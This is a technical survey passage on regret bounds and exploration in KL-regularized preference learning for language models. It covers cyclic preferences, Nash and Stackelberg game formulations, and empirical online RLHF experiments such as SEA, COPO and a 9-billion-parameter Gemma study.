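For K separate options without prompts, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, determine the best possible regret almost exactly. The learner again sees numerical rewards. Up to logarithmic factors in K and 1/δ, a version of KL-UCB has regret of order

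- (K/β) · log²T if β is at least √(K/T)
- √(KT log T) if β is smaller.

Their lower bounds are of order (K/β) · log(β²T/K) and √(KT)/log K, so in the first case the upper and lower bounds differ by at most about a factor of log T.

The change from one rate to the other follows from the formula with tanh. After t rounds divided evenly among K options, the learner knows each reward to within about √(K/t). While this error is larger than β, the regret per round is about as large as the error, as it would be without a penalty. Once the error falls below β, after about K/β² rounds, the regret per round scales with the square of the error. For ten options, this takes about 1,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 100,000 at β = 0.01.

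Ji and colleagues simulated four options for a million rounds. Without a penalty, worst-case regret grew as √T. With a penalty, its growth gradually slowed, and stronger penalties slowed it more.

The upper bounds hold with high probability, not just on average. Proving this required more than a standard concentration inequality, which would have added a term of order √T and cancelled the gain from the penalty.

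### When no candidate reward is correct

All these bounds assume that the function class contains the true reward or preference function. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the function in the class closest to the true reward.

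The squared-error argument also applies here, so the optimal policy for the closest function falls short by at most ζ²/β per round. For ζ = 0.02 and β = 0.1 this bound is 0.004, whereas without a penalty the loss could reach 2ζ = 0.04. The per-round loss never disappears, so the total loss over T rounds grows in proportion to T.

Their optimistic algorithm includes ζ in its bonus. The regret bound has extra terms that depend on ζ, and it reduces to the result of Zhao and colleagues when ζ is zero. The learner has to know ζ in advance, which is hard for a language model because one badly misjudged response is enough to make ζ large. For problems with several steps, the theorem also assumes, rather than proves, that the learner's confidence bounds are valid.

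### How each round improves the next

The limit on how far a good policy can depart from the reference model has another consequence. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy with a high penalised value must also cover the optimal policy well. They measure coverage by the average of π⋆(y|x)/π(y|x) over responses from the optimal policy π⋆. This is 1 if the two policies are identical and large if π rarely gives the responses that π⋆ prefers. For rewards between 0 and R, it is at most

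1 + κ · (shortfall of π)/β,

where κ is of order e^(2R/β). Without a penalty, no such bound is possible. If two responses are almost equally good, a policy that always gives the slightly worse one has a tiny shortfall but never samples the other.

The bound is useful only if the penalty is strong. For R = 1 and β = 1, κ is 9.3, so a policy with a shortfall of 0.1 has a coverage ratio below 2. If β is 0.1 instead, the formula guarantees a ratio below 2 only for shortfalls below about 2 · 10^(−10).

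Huang and colleagues use the result to learn from imperfect reward models. A developer may already have a reward model for another language, or a rule that compares summaries with ones written by experts, without knowing how closely either matches people's preferences. The algorithm estimates the value of each model's optimal policy and collects some of its data with the policy whose estimate is highest. High value implies good coverage, so this choice helps exploration as well as performance. The candidates also include a policy that the learner fits offline to its own past data. If one of the reward models is good, the early regret is small. Later, the regret grows as √T rather than logarithmically, but without a factor for the eluder dimension or coverability of the class.

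Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, follow coverage from round to round in online DPO. In their version, each round uses only a new batch of n labelled pairs, not all labels so far. The policies have d adjustable weights on known features, and the optimal weights lie within a distance R of the reference model's. Let C(r) be the worst coverage of the optimal policy by any policy within distance r of it. If the current policy is within r of the optimum, then the next one is within r′, where

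(r′)² is proportional to C(r)/n.

A smaller distance means better coverage, so the next batch is more informative and the distance shrinks again. If n is large enough relative to C(R), the distance falls by at least a constant factor per round until it reaches the limit set by the noise in a single batch.

A learner that keeps sampling from the reference model doesn't benefit from this effect. To bring the weights within ε of the optimum, it needs about C(R)/ε² labels in the worst case. The online learner needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) · log(R/ε). For C(R) = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the first learner needs about a million labels and the online learner about 46,000, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors.

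The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy class that contains the optimal policy, and responses from that policy that vary in every direction of the feature space. It also assumes a limit on how irregularly C(r) grows. The constants are large. With d = 10 and rewards on the scale Kim and colleagues assume, their formula requires a batch of more than 280,000 · C(R) labels. The initial coverage can also be very poor, since C(R) may grow exponentially with R, and R is proportional to 1/β when the rewards are fixed.

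Kim and colleagues also show that planned exploration can make the number of labels needed independent of the initial coverage. The learner draws half of its data from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, chosen before training to cover the feature space evenly. Two rounds with about dR²/ε² labels each are enough. However, the learner has to solve a separate optimisation problem for every prompt to construct this distribution.

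### Whether deliberate exploration is necessary

These results seem to conflict with the proofs that sampling from the current policy can fail. In Xie and colleagues' two-response example, the time online DPO takes to find the good response grows exponentially in 1/β, and Li and Yan found long delays even for some optimistic algorithms. Yet Wu and colleagues prove logarithmic regret without any exploration bonus.

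The constant in front of log T explains this. At β = 0.01, the delay in the example adds about 17,000 to the regret, while the factor e^(1/β) in the greedy bound is about 10^43. The bound is correct, but it allows a far longer delay than the one in the example. The definition of regret is not the cause, because Xie and colleagues also include the penalty when they measure the shortfall.

Wu and colleagues ask whether their exponential factor is necessary. The example suggests that greedy sampling can't avoid such a factor, though a much smaller exponent might be enough. If the learner keeps its initial estimate until it sees an informative label, it has to wait until the reference model produces the good response. The bound for optimism contains 1/β but no exponential in 1/β. Deliberate exploration can therefore speed up learning a great deal when the penalty is weak, but may be unnecessary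 when it is strong. Lee and colleagues' bound for greedy sampling is compatible with this, because they assume the coverage that the reference model in the example lacks.

The definition of regret explains why log T regret doesn't contradict the classical lower bound of √(KT) for ordinary bandits. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, the reference model gives both responses equally often, and β = 1. The optimal penalised policy still gives the worse response 27 percent of the time. Its penalised regret is zero, but over 10,000 rounds it earns about 2,700 less reward than a policy that always gives the better response.

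Reducing β narrows this difference. If the reference model chooses each of K responses equally often, the penalty for always choosing the best one is β log K, so the optimal penalised policy earns at most that much less reward per round. Over T rounds, the total loss of reward is at most about βT log K plus the penalised regret, which is about K/β up to logarithmic factors. Both terms are about √(KT) when β is about √(K/T), again up to logarithmic factors. The penalty therefore loses its advantage when the goal is to choose the best response every time.

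*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) uses a third definition of regret, which counts only the reward lost by giving the response that the fitted reward model ranks first. Under this definition, the total expected regret of greedy sampling stays below a constant however long it runs, because the ranking can be right long before the policy's probabilities are. The result requires the best response to beat all others by a minimum margin under every candidate reward function. The definition excludes losses from the random responses that the learner proposes to collect labels, so the result matters more for later use of the reward model than for users during training.

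### Which bound is smaller at 60,000 labels

Take the earlier class of weighted sums of ten features, for which the logarithm of the covering number is about 46. Suppose the learner collects T = 60,000 labels, about as many as the UltraFeedback dataset provides. Then log T is 11 and log(NT) is 57. Ignoring constants, there are three bounds on the penalised regret to compare:

- greedy sampling: (1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(NT)
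- optimism, using the squared-error argument: (1/β) · d · log T · log(NT)
- optimism, using the ordinary argument: √(T · d · log T · log(NT)).

The ordinary argument works for every β because it doesn't use the curvature of the penalty. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the slope of the logistic link stays above 0.19, so learning from duels instead of ratings changes only the constants.

| β | Greedy sampling | Optimism, squared error | Optimism, ordinary argument |
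|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,600 | 6,300 | 19,400 |
| 0.5 | 68,000 | 12,500 | 19,400 |
| 0.1 | 3 · 10^12 | 63,000 | 19,400 |
| 0.02 | 8 · 10^47 | 310,000 | 19,400 |

Greedy sampling has the smallest bound at β = 1, and optimism with the squared-error argument has the smallest at β = 0.5. Below about β = 0.32, the old √T bound is the smallest. Kim and colleagues report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1 in practice. At β = 0.02, the logarithmic bound for optimism would become smaller than the √T bound only after about 27 million labels. If rewards range over more than one unit, β has to be divided by that range, which weakens the penalty further.

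Even the bound of 19,400 allows an average shortfall of 0.32 per round on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Therefore, at the penalties developers normally use, none of these worst-case bounds can explain why a language model improves after tens of thousands of comparisons. An explanation would need assumptions that hold for real reference models, such as that they already give good responses fairly often.

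## Preferences that no reward can explain

When preferences form a cycle, no hidden reward can reproduce them, however flexible the function class is. The learner then needs a different objective and different algorithms. How much this matters depends on how often real preferences cycle and how badly a learner performs if it fits a reward anyway.

### How often preferences cycle

Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A may have made a mistake. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) used response times to separate mistakes from real cycles. It reanalysed two experiments in which people chose repeatedly between pairs of lotteries. The average participant's majority choices violated transitivity in 20.6 percent of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 15.4 percent in the second. People choose slowly and make most of their mistakes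 when two options are almost equally attractive, so cycles that come from mistakes should contain slow choices. But in 54 percent of the violations in the first experiment and 90 percent in the second, every choice was faster than the participant's median.

One participant chose a 41 percent chance of $400 over a 38 percent chance of $425 in 65 percent of trials, and the $425 lottery over a 35 percent chance of $450 in 90 percent. But the same person chose the $450 lottery over the $400 one in 60 percent of trials. These three percentages add up to 215, and the sum could be at most 200 if the choices came from a mixture of fixed rankings. The excess alone could be due to chance, but the cycle also passed a stricter test that compares the full distributions of response times.

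There is less evidence of cycles in preferences over chatbot answers than over lotteries. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and similar papers test their methods on cycles they construct by judging one pair of responses on honesty and the next on helpfulness. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulated populations that mix the six possible rankings of three responses in random proportions. About 6 percent of these populations had a cycle. The rate may differ in real populations, which are not random mixtures, and longer lists of responses offer more chances for a cycle.

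Developers often replace annotators with language models, whose preferences can be cyclic. For long answers, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, measured transitivity violation rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. Tossing a coin for each pair would give 25 percent. Some of the cycles may come from the order of presentation, since swapping the two answers made Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 about two percentage points less accurate.

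*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested language models' own preferences. In every combination of model and dataset, the preferences violated strong stochastic transitivity more than noise around a single ranking could explain. Such violations rule out a single reward, but they can occur without a cycle. If A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6 and A beats C with 0.7, the order is still A, B, C, but strong transitivity fails because it requires A to beat C with probability at least 0.9.

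### Whether a reward is good enough

If cycles are uncommon, a reward may still be a good approximation. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, compared the two approaches directly. From the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same data, they trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a preference model, which reads both responses together and predicts the winner. Their accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, was:

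| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 99.4 | 65.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Preference model | 98.9 | 65.2 | 89.5 | 94.8 |

The only large difference is in reasoning. Cycles probably have little to do with it, because a correct solution should beat an incorrect one in any pairing. The difference may arise because errors are easier to spot when both solutions are seen side by side.

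When preferences form a cycle, however, the fitted reward depends on which pairs people happened to compare, as Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. In the earlier cycle, A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with 0.8 and C beats A with 0.7. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards rank A first if the data contain no duels between A and C, B first if there are none between A and B, and C first if there are none between B and C. An online learner chooses which pairs to compare, so its choices can determine which response it ranks first.

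### A game between two policies

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed learning a preference model instead and treating training as a game. Two policies π₁ and π₂ answer the same prompt, and each tries to give the preferred response. With the usual penalty, the first policy maximises and the second minimises

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ beats π₂) − β · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

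At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing on its own. Both equilibrium policies are the same policy π⋆, which without the penalty is a von Neumann winner. With the penalty it is unique and satisfies

π⋆(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y beats π⋆ | x)/β).

This is the earlier formula for the optimal policy, with the probability of beating π⋆ in place of the reward. But π⋆ now appears on both sides, so the formula doesn't give it directly.

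The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. For a policy π that plays both sides, it is

gap(π) = max over π₁ of J(π₁, π) − min over π₂ of J(π, π₂).

Without a penalty, this is twice the margin by which the strongest opponent beats π. In the example, a policy that always gives A has a gap of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, because C beats it seven times out of ten. Always giving B has a gap of 0.2, an even mixture of all three responses has a gap of 0.13, and the von Neumann winner has a gap of zero. The gap thus shows the flaw in always giving A, even though that policy has zero regret when the only opponent is the von Neumann winner.

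Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also represents a divided population better. Suppose 30 percent of people always prefer B to A, 35 percent always prefer A to C, and 35 percent always prefer C to B, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. The equilibrium gives A and B with probability 0.35 each and C with probability 0.30, while a policy that maximises a fitted reward always gives A. If the first group grows to 36 percent and the others shrink to 32 percent each, the equilibrium moves slightly, to 0.32 for A and B and 0.36 for C, but the reward-maximising policy switches entirely to B. The argument is weaker when the policy is penalised for moving away from a reference model, because the fitted rewards are nearly equal here and the penalty would keep the policy close to that model in both cases.

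### Two copies of the same environment

For problems with states, Wang and colleagues turn the search for a von Neumann winner into a two-player Markov game, in which both players' actions affect what happens next. Each player acts in its own copy of the original environment. At the end of the episode, the first player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its trajectory to the second player's. Each player may react only to the history of its own copy, because the final policy will have no opponent to observe. Every equilibrium of this restricted game consists of two von Neumann winners.

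If preferences depend only on the final states, the players can learn independently. Each runs an algorithm for adversarial Markov decision processes, where transitions stay the same but rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. After each episode, the player whose final state won receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0. From one player's point of view, the opponent's changing policy is a changing reward for reaching each final state. If both have low regret, adding their regrets shows that a policy drawn at random from those they have played has a small duality gap, much as in the sparring algorithm of Dudík and colleagues.

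With S states, A actions and H steps, a known efficient algorithm needs about S²AH³/ε² episodes to reach a gap of ε. For 20 states, five actions, five steps and ε = 0.1, that is 25 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For linear problems with d features, the bound is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, so halving the gap multiplies the bound by 128.

Independent learning breaks down when people judge the whole trajectory, because these algorithms expect a reward that depends on the current state and action. Wang and colleagues then use an optimistic method that keeps confidence sets for both the preferences and the transitions. For many kinds of problem, the number of episodes is of order

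(d_P · n · log N_P + d_M · log N_M)/ε²,

where d_P and d_M measure how hard the transition and preference classes are to explore, N_P and N_M are the numbers of functions in them, and n is the number of exploration policies the method uses. The result covers far more problems, including those where the learner sees only part of the state, but it comes without an efficient way to search the confidence sets.

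A language model's final state contains the whole response, so every preference between responses is a preference between final states. But the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the response.

### Computing an equilibrium

Even with a perfect preference model, a simple update rule can fail to find the equilibrium. If each new policy gave the response most likely to beat the current one, the policies would cycle from A to C to B and back to A forever. Standard learning methods take smaller steps, but typically only the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, and storing many copies of a language model takes a lot of memory.

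The algorithm of Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD, avoids this by pulling the opponent towards the reference model. With step size η, each round does the following:

1. It forms a mixed opponent π̃, with probabilities proportional to π(y|x)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y|x)^(ηβ).
2. It computes each response's probability of beating π̃.
3. The new policy gives each response with probability proportional to π̃(y|x) · exp(η · P(y beats π̃ | x)).

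Munos and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the latest policy itself converges to the penalised equilibrium, and its KL divergence from that equilibrium shrinks as 1/T after T rounds. For a language model, they replace steps 2 and 3 with reinforcement learning, rewarding each response with its predicted probability of beating a response from π̃.

The proof covers a table of responses and a known preference model, so it does not establish how many comparisons a learner needs, or which ones.

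### Learning the preferences at the same time

Ye and colleagues gave an answer for general function classes, using the same two roles as Xiong and colleagues. In each of T batches, their learner:

1. fits a preference function P̂ to all labels by maximum likelihood
2. computes the penalised equilibrium for P̂, which becomes the main policy
3. chooses as the second policy, the enhancer, the opponent whose result against the main policy is most uncertain
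4. collects m comparisons between the two policies.

Uncertainty here is the largest disagreement between P̂ and any other candidate about this duel, divided by their disagreement on past duels.

The enhancer has to be uncertain relative to the main policy because the main policy can score below ½ only in duels that P̂ gets wrong. Let π̃ be the opponent that does best against the main policy under the true preferences. The main policy is an equilibrium under P̂, so its estimated score against π̃ is at least ½. If its true score is below ½, P̂ must be wrong about this duel by at least the shortfall. The learner can't identify π̃, but the main policy's duel with the enhancer is at least as uncertain as its duel with π̃, so comparisons with the enhancer limit the possible error.

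Let d be the eluder coefficient, a relative of the eluder dimension that caps the sum of the squared uncertainties. After about 2d batches, at least one batch must have a squared uncertainty of at most ½. If the class contains the true preference function, the main policy of that batch is within ε of equilibrium with high probability, provided that each batch contains

m = 18T · log(2TN/δ)/ε²

comparisons, where N is the number of candidate functions. The total is of order d² · log N/ε² and does not depend on β. For d = 10, log N = 46, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 38 million comparisons.

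Steps 2 and 3 are impractical for a language model. Ye and colleagues approximate the equilibrium by self-play and replace the enhancer with the winner of a small tournament among the main policy's own responses. The tournament favours strong responses rather than uncertain ones. Their model, trained from Zephyr-SFT, had a win rate of 17.7 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with about 9.3 percent for two offline methods. The comparison shows a benefit from collecting new labels, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of dropping the reward.

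### A simple model of cycles

A general preference class needs a prediction for every pair of responses. The generalized bilinear model of Lee and colleagues needs only features of single responses, as a linear reward does. It assumes

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(φ(x,y)ᵀ Θ φ(x,y′)),

where Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. Swapping the responses therefore reverses the sign of the expression inside σ, and the two probabilities add up to one.

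With two features, Θ can be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The expression for features (a, b) against (a′, b′) is then ab′ − ba′. Place three responses evenly around a circle:

- A has features (1, 0)
- B has features (−0.5, 0.87)
- C has features (−0.5, −0.87).

The expression is 1 · 0.87 − 0 · (−0.5) = 0.87 for A against B, and it is also 0.87 for B against C and for C against A. With the logistic link, each response beats the next about 70 percent of the time, so the preferences form a cycle. The same matrix also covers ordinary rewards. If every response has features (r, 1), the expression becomes r − r′, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

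Two features can't represent both a cycle and a response that beats everything in it. The expression is positive when the second response lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from the first. For a fourth response to beat A, B and C, all three would have to lie within the same half-turn, but responses in a cycle must be spread around the full circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) reports that, in practice, a two-dimensional version of the model could not learn a cycle when a dominant response was also present. Four features are enough, two for the reward and two for the cycle.

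Lee and colleagues' greedy algorithm plays the equilibrium of the fitted matrix against a fixed exploration policy. Its logarithmic regret comes from the symmetry of the model. When a policy plays against itself, errors in Θ cancel on average, so they matter only to the extent that the strongest opponent differs from the policy. The penalty keeps that difference small when differing would gain little, so the loss is proportional to the square of the error.

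The drawback is the coverage assumption, which requires the exploration policy's features to have an average squared component of at least C_min in every direction. Since features have length at most 1, C_min can't exceed 1/d. Even when C_min equals 1/d, the algorithm's other bound, d² · √(T/C_min), is of order d^2.5 · √T. With ten features and 60,000 comparisons, this is about 77,000, which is more than the number of rounds.

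A second algorithm explores first and then keeps a single policy. It is designed for the case where Θ has a low rank 2r, meaning only a few independent cycles or rewards matter. Its regret is of order √(rT/β)/C_min² or r^(1/3) · T^(2/3)/C_min^(4/3), depending on how long it explores. With C_min = 1/d, the first bound is smaller than d^2.5 · √T if r is below βd. However, the theorem also requires T to be at least about d⁵r in that case, or 10^18 for 4,096 features.

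### Exploring without a preference model

Several practical methods skip the preference model and update the policy directly from comparisons. One of them, INPO, uses a squared loss on pairs of responses to approximate small steps towards the equilibrium. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that INPO can fail for the same reason as online DPO. In its example, INPO with batches of size n keeps a constant duality gap for T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ if 4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4β)). For β = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, n(T + 1) can be as large as 1.8 billion.

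Their algorithm, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds deliberate exploration. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner collects pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from an explorer. It estimates how often each collected response beats the current policy by comparing it with fresh responses.
2. It fits the next policy to these estimates with a squared loss, plus a term that raises the probability of the current policy's own recent responses.
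3. It chooses the next explorer as the policy on whose responses the new policy could differ most from some other candidate policy, relative to their differences on the data so far.

The term in step 2 keeps each update small. XPO's term has the opposite effect, pushing the policy away from familiar responses. In ENPO, the explorer handles exploration. It resembles the enhancer of Ye and colleagues, but measures disagreement between policies instead of between preference functions. ENPO therefore needs no preference model and no minimax oracle (a subroutine that solves the whole game). Step 3 still requires a hard search over pairs of policies.

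The regret grows as √T, with a factor of about 1/β² instead of one exponential in 1/β. But T is the number of rounds, and round t requires about t³ comparisons because the learner must re-estimate the win rate of every collected response against the new policy. The total after T rounds is about T⁴/4 comparisons, so halving the average gap takes four times as many rounds and 256 times as many comparisons. Nan and colleagues did not try to optimise the batch size.

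A variant called BENPO brings back the preference model and the minimax oracle to achieve regret of order (d/β) · log T. The logarithmic bound in Lee and colleagues' theorem depends on C_min and has no factor exponential in 1/β, although Nan and colleagues write that it has one.

| Method | Main assumption | Needs a minimax oracle? | Guarantee, up to logarithmic factors in the class size |
|---|---|---|---|
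| Ye and colleagues | class contains the true preferences | yes | d²/ε² comparisons, for any β |
| Lee and colleagues, greedy | bilinear preferences, good coverage | yes | regret d⁴(log T)²/(βC_min) or d²√(T/C_min) |
| ENPO | class contains nearly all ideal policy updates | no | regret √T/β², with t³ comparisons in round t |
| BENPO | class contains the true preferences | yes | regret (d/β) · log T |

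In their experiments, Nan and colleagues replaced the explorer with an approximation that needs less computation. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their method reached a win rate of 47.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 45.8 for INPO and 40.8 for XPO, each at its best setting. At INPO's best step size, the new method was slightly worse than INPO, at 44.3 percent. With steps eight times larger, the new method had its best result, while INPO fell to 26.8 percent, below the starting model. The gain is therefore mostly in stability at larger step sizes. It can't come from handling cyclic preferences, because a reward model supplied the training labels, and a reward model's preferences don't cycle.

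### Letting one player answer the other

Pásztor and colleagues object that when no response beats all others, the equilibrium policy chooses its response at random even without a penalty, which is undesirable where users need consistent answers. Both policies also have to learn against a changing opponent. They propose a Stackelberg game instead, in which a leader gives a response and a follower sees it before giving its own. The leader maximises its chance of winning, and the follower minimises the leader's chance.

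Without a penalty, this game always has a solution in which neither player randomises. The follower gives the response most likely to beat the one it sees, so the leader chooses the response whose highest probability of losing to any other is lowest. In the running example, A loses to C with probability 0.7, B to A with 0.6 and C to B with 0.8, so the leader gives B and the follower answers A. If the user is still dissatisfied, the follower can respond to A with C, then to C with B, and continue round the cycle.

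Suppose the population splits evenly among the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and a user keeps asking until she gets her favourite. Independent draws from the equilibrium include it within two attempts 56 percent of the time and within three attempts 70 percent of the time. With a leader and follower, the figures are 67 and 100 percent. However, a system that drew from the equilibrium but never repeated a response would do equally well here. The follower's advantage would come with long texts, where it is hard to tell whether a new response just rewords an old one.

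A fixed leader also loses the equilibrium's guarantee that nothing beats it more than half the time, since people prefer A to the leader's response, B, six times out of ten. And when two responses have nearly equal worst defeats, a small change in the population can switch the leader from one to the other, just as it can switch a reward-maximising policy.

Pásztor and colleagues trained a single small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to play both leader and follower, prompting the follower to improve the previous answer. The leader's responses did about as well as those of a model trained with Nash-MD, winning 50.3 percent of comparisons. The follower's responses won 59.4 percent against Nash-MD and 60.5 percent against the leader's, but required generating a second response. The follower also improved responses from models it had not trained with. With a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, the follower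 raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.0 to 44.6 percent, but accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 71.7 to 61.9 percent.

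## Experiments with language models

In experiments with language models, researchers use a few reward models in place of the theory's confidence sets and search a short list of sampled responses instead of all possible ones.

### Choosing duels for a fixed model

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model. For each prompt, Google's small model Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and the learner chose two of them for a duel. They compared four ways of choosing:

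- Passive exploration takes two random responses.
- Boltzmann exploration also draws at random but favours responses with a high estimated reward.
- Infomax takes the pair whose predicted outcome is most uncertain.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two reward models at random and takes the best response under each.

Infomax and double Thompson sampling need a measure of uncertainty, which came from an ensemble of ten small networks that take the same features of a response as input. Each network starts from different random weights, and training penalizes distance from those starting weights. The networks' predictions therefore tend to be similar where there are many labels and to differ elsewhere.

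To measure progress, the reward model picked the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, and this response was compared with a single one from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth as many labels to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it uses labels on responses already known to be poor. Saha's algorithm for linear rewards avoids this by discarding every response that clearly loses to another, a step infomax leaves out.

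### Training the language model at the same time

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, update the language model as well. Each round of their method, SEA, has four steps:

1. The current model writes 20 responses to a prompt.
2. The learner draws one of 20 reward networks at random and picks the response that this network rates highest.
3. It picks as the opponent the response whose duel with that one has the most uncertain outcome.
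4. The label trains the reward networks and, through DPO, the language model.

After the first thousand labels, a random reward network, rather than an annotator, labels about 30 percent of the language model's training pairs.

"Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs" reports experiments in which models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts from up to 50,000 labels given by a separate reward model. Online DPO with random pairs learned faster than offline DPO at every size, and SEA needed 2 to 5 times fewer labels than online DPO. An older method, Active Preference Learning (APL), clearly beat random pairs at the smallest size but had almost no advantage at the largest. XPO was slightly better than random pairs at the smallest size but fell short at the larger ones. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, XPO beat random pairs and APL did worse than them, while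 SEA still did best.

The experiments also test SEA's components separately. With the smallest model, choosing pairs with the ensemble worked better than choosing them at random, and training on labels from the ensemble improved results further. A version that never updated the language model, as in the work of Dwaracherla and colleagues, stopped improving early because its candidate responses never got better.

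The experiments also supported the theory's distinction between low regret and a good final policy. Choosing both responses by Thompson sampling gave the best responses during training but the worst final model. Choosing the most uncertain pair gave the worst responses during training but a better final model. SEA's mixture of the two gave the best final model. Liu and colleagues add that DPO makes only small updates when both responses are similarly good, a reason for Thompson sampling's weaker final model that bandit theory does not cover.

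### Counting responses that never repeat

In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-Based Exploration*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add a bonus of about 1/√N to a response seen N times, which is the usual measure of uncertainty in a finite problem. Long responses rarely repeat, so their method, COPO, estimates N with a small network.

Each time a response appears in the data, the learner attaches a new list of random labels to it, each +1 or −1. The network is trained to predict these labels from the response's features, and its best prediction is their average. After N appearances, the square of this average is 1/N on average. Similar responses have similar features, so the network partly counts them together.

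Bai and colleagues ran three rounds of training and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without adjusting for answer length.

| Starting model | Measure | Online DPO | SELM | COPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | adjusted | 22.2% | 24.3% | 26.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | unadjusted | 19.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | adjusted | 33.2% | 34.7% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | unadjusted | 32.2% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

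COPO's advantage is clear for Zephyr, but for Llama 3 it depends on the measure. In the last round, Zephyr's responses grew longer and its adjusted win rate fell slightly. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus rewards long responses because they differ from earlier ones.

Counts are an imperfect measure of uncertainty in duels. Suppose A has been compared with B a thousand times, and C with D a thousand times. All four responses have high counts, so their bonuses are small, but the learner has no information about whether A is better than C. The matrix V in the linear algorithms would capture this uncertainty, because it records differences between the compared responses.

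### Online learning with a 9-billion-parameter model

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report much larger savings than the factors of 2 to 5 that they attribute to earlier work. They started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had undergone supervised training but not RLHF. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and other topics, and each prompt received one label. They simulated the annotators with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses and drew the winner at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

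They compared four algorithms, which collect labels in batches of 64:

- In offline RLHF, the starting model writes all the responses. The learner fits a reward model to the labels and then trains the language model against it.
- In periodic RLHF, the learner repeats this training from scratch after every 25,600 labels, and the newest language model writes the next responses.
- In online RLHF, the learner adjusts both models after every batch. The current model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and two random ones fight a duel.
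- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF, but the learner chooses the most informative pair of the 16 responses.

All four train the language model in a similar way. For a pair of responses, the reward model predicts the probability p that the first beats the second. The update then changes the log-probability of the first response in proportion to p − ½ and that of the second in proportion to ½ − p. A penalty keeps the language model close to a moving average of its own recent parameters instead of a fixed reference model.

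Both online algorithms train the language model on four pairs for every label. One is the pair the annotator judged. Each of the other three combines a response whose estimated reward is high with one whose estimated reward is low, and needs no label. These extra pairs depend on a reward model, which may explain why methods without one did worse. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the language model directly from the labels, and their best attempt improved only somewhat on offline RLHF. They give few details of these attempts, so the result is weak evidence about any particular method, such as XPO.

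### Preventing collapse

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the update signal. If the reward model gives one response a 73 percent chance of beating another, the signals for the two responses are 0.23 and −0.23 without the nudge. With an illustrative value of ε = 0.05, they are 0.28 and −0.18.

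Asghari and colleagues do not explain why this works. A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a sampled response moves probability to other text, including text that is worse than either response. The nudge weakens this effect by making the model slightly more likely to write what it already writes. Stopping training early or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse, but produced worse models.

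### Finding the informative pair

For information-directed exploration, the reward model has one main head and an ensemble of 100 additional ones. Each head is a small network that turns the language model's features into a reward. Each additional head combines a fixed random network with one trained on the labels. The trained network can cancel the random one where there are labels, but elsewhere the heads' rewards still differ. The ensemble adds less than 5 percent to the number of parameters.

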